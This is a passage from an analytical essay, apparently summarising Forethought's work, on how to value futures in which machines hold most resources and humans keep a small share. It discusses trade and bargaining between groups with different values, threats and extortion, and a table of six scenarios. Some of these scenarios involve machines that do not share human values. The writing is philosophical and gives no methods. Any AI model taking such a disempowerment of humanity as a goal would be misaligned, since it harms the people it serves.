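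These probabilities are guesses, and the inevitability is an assumption. But the calculation makes it hard to dismiss the danger just because countries today can make uncompetitive choices, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than coal. Assadi argues that this freedom may be temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out every inefficient custom. If growth and invention slowed, the pressure could return. Advanced AI might help preserve a civilisation's values for as long as it lasted, because machines don't age and their owners could reset any that drifted. The third condition is the most hopeful for a small minority, because the minority would need the ability to defend itself but not to govern anyone else.

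### Trade and threats

A minority can also trade some of its share for changes in what the majority does. Suppose that m is −0.01 because the machines use workers that suffer, and that replacing them with workers that don't would take a ten-millionth of all resources. The minority controls a millionth, so it could provide this with a tenth of its share. The value of the future would rise from −0.009999 to 0.0000009, a gain about 100,000 times as large as the value the minority gave up.

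Trades like this work because the two sides care about different things. Forethought compares them to a rich collector buying most of the surviving Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait. He can do this with a tiny share of the world's wealth because few other people want the coins as much as he does. People with common-sense values might similarly take the Milky Way and leave all other reachable galaxies to people with total utilitarian values, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. The "humanity forever" and "Worthy Successor" camps might be able to make a similar bargain.

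Compromise can also be better than fighting when both sides want the same place. In an example from *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, deep ecologists want to protect wild nature, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fought for complete control with equal chances of winning, each side's expected value would be 50. If the animal welfarists instead used the methods that disturbed nature least, each side could get 60 for certain.

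Linear values leave much less room for such bargains. If humans and machines both want as much as possible of everything, and the best use of a star for one is worthless to the other, neither has anything to offer that it values little. A shared use might satisfy both. For example, if one side wanted happiness and the other wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Values that seem similar can be the hardest to reconcile. Forethought points out that two people who both consider worship supremely important, but worship different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

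It would therefore help to know how much of the universe people with good linear values would own before any trading began. Linear values are rare today, but extremely rich people may adopt them once their ordinary wants are satisfied. These values needn't be generous, since someone could want ever more galaxies as a collection, or ever more statues of himself. As a rough guess, Forethought suggests that altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people would make up only 1% of the linear group.

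This also affects when to bargain. People who still have ordinary wants may happily give up distant galaxies in return for security and comfort. Once they have both, they may want the galaxies too, and would then demand much more in return for giving them up.

Threats could undo most of these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of their share to people who are more willing.

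Carrying out threats could do enormous damage even if it used few resources, because some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them. Suppose machines achieve an m of 0.1, but carrying out threats uses a thousandth of all resources and does a hundred times as much harm per unit of resources as the best use does good. The threats would then contribute −0.1 and cancel almost all the good in the universe.

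The next table gives the prospects Forethought sees for reaching a future close to the best possible through trade.

| Kind of value | If some threats are carried out | If threats are prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating, goods and bads added together, bads not weighted heavily | Good | Good |
| Saturating, goods and bads added together, bads weighted heavily | Poor | Much better |
| Saturating, goods and bads added separately | Poor, and the future may be worse than nothing | Much better |
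| Linear, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and poor if others want incompatible things | Still poor |
| Linear, bads weighted heavily | Poor | Still poor |

Preventing threats is therefore very valuable on most of these views, even if it takes a lot of resources, but it isn't clear how to do it. Superintelligent advisers could make contracts that nobody can break, which would help honest traders but also make threats more believable. Even a legal system that banned extortion might not be stable, because those who profit from threats would have to accept it.

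Trade also depends on rules that let minorities take part. Under simple majority rule, the machines could ban something they cared little about but that people valued above everything else. If a handful of people or machines held all the power, there might be no one with good values at the negotiations.

### The six futures

The table applies both kinds of value to the six futures. It assumes that people in B together have secure use of a millionth of all resources, and that each person in C has the same amount as each person in B, which comes to a trillionth of all resources in total.

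| Future | Minority share | Linear value | Saturating value, with k = one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | close to 1, if people use their power well | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| B | one millionth | almost equal to m | 0.999 |
| C | one trillionth | almost equal to m | 0.001 |
| D | close to 1 if the machines share human values, otherwise 0 | close to 1, otherwise m | close to 1, otherwise 0 |
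| E | 0, if value needs experience | 0 | 0 |
| F | close to 1, if uploads keep their values and their power | close to 1 | close to 1 |

The scores on linear and saturating values differ most for B. If m is zero, B is almost a total loss on linear values and almost perfect on saturating ones. C has a low saturating score because B and C use the same k, and C's ten thousand people are a thousandth of what would half satisfy the person judging. Someone who wanted only a single lasting human community, whatever its size, would choose a much smaller k. If k were one part in a thousand trillion, C would also score 0.999.

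The entry for D depends on what "human values" include. If they are aims such as knowledge, kindness and beauty, machines can hold them after the last human has died, and the minority share can be close to 1. If they include the wish that people exist, the machines in D can't satisfy it unless they bring humans back.
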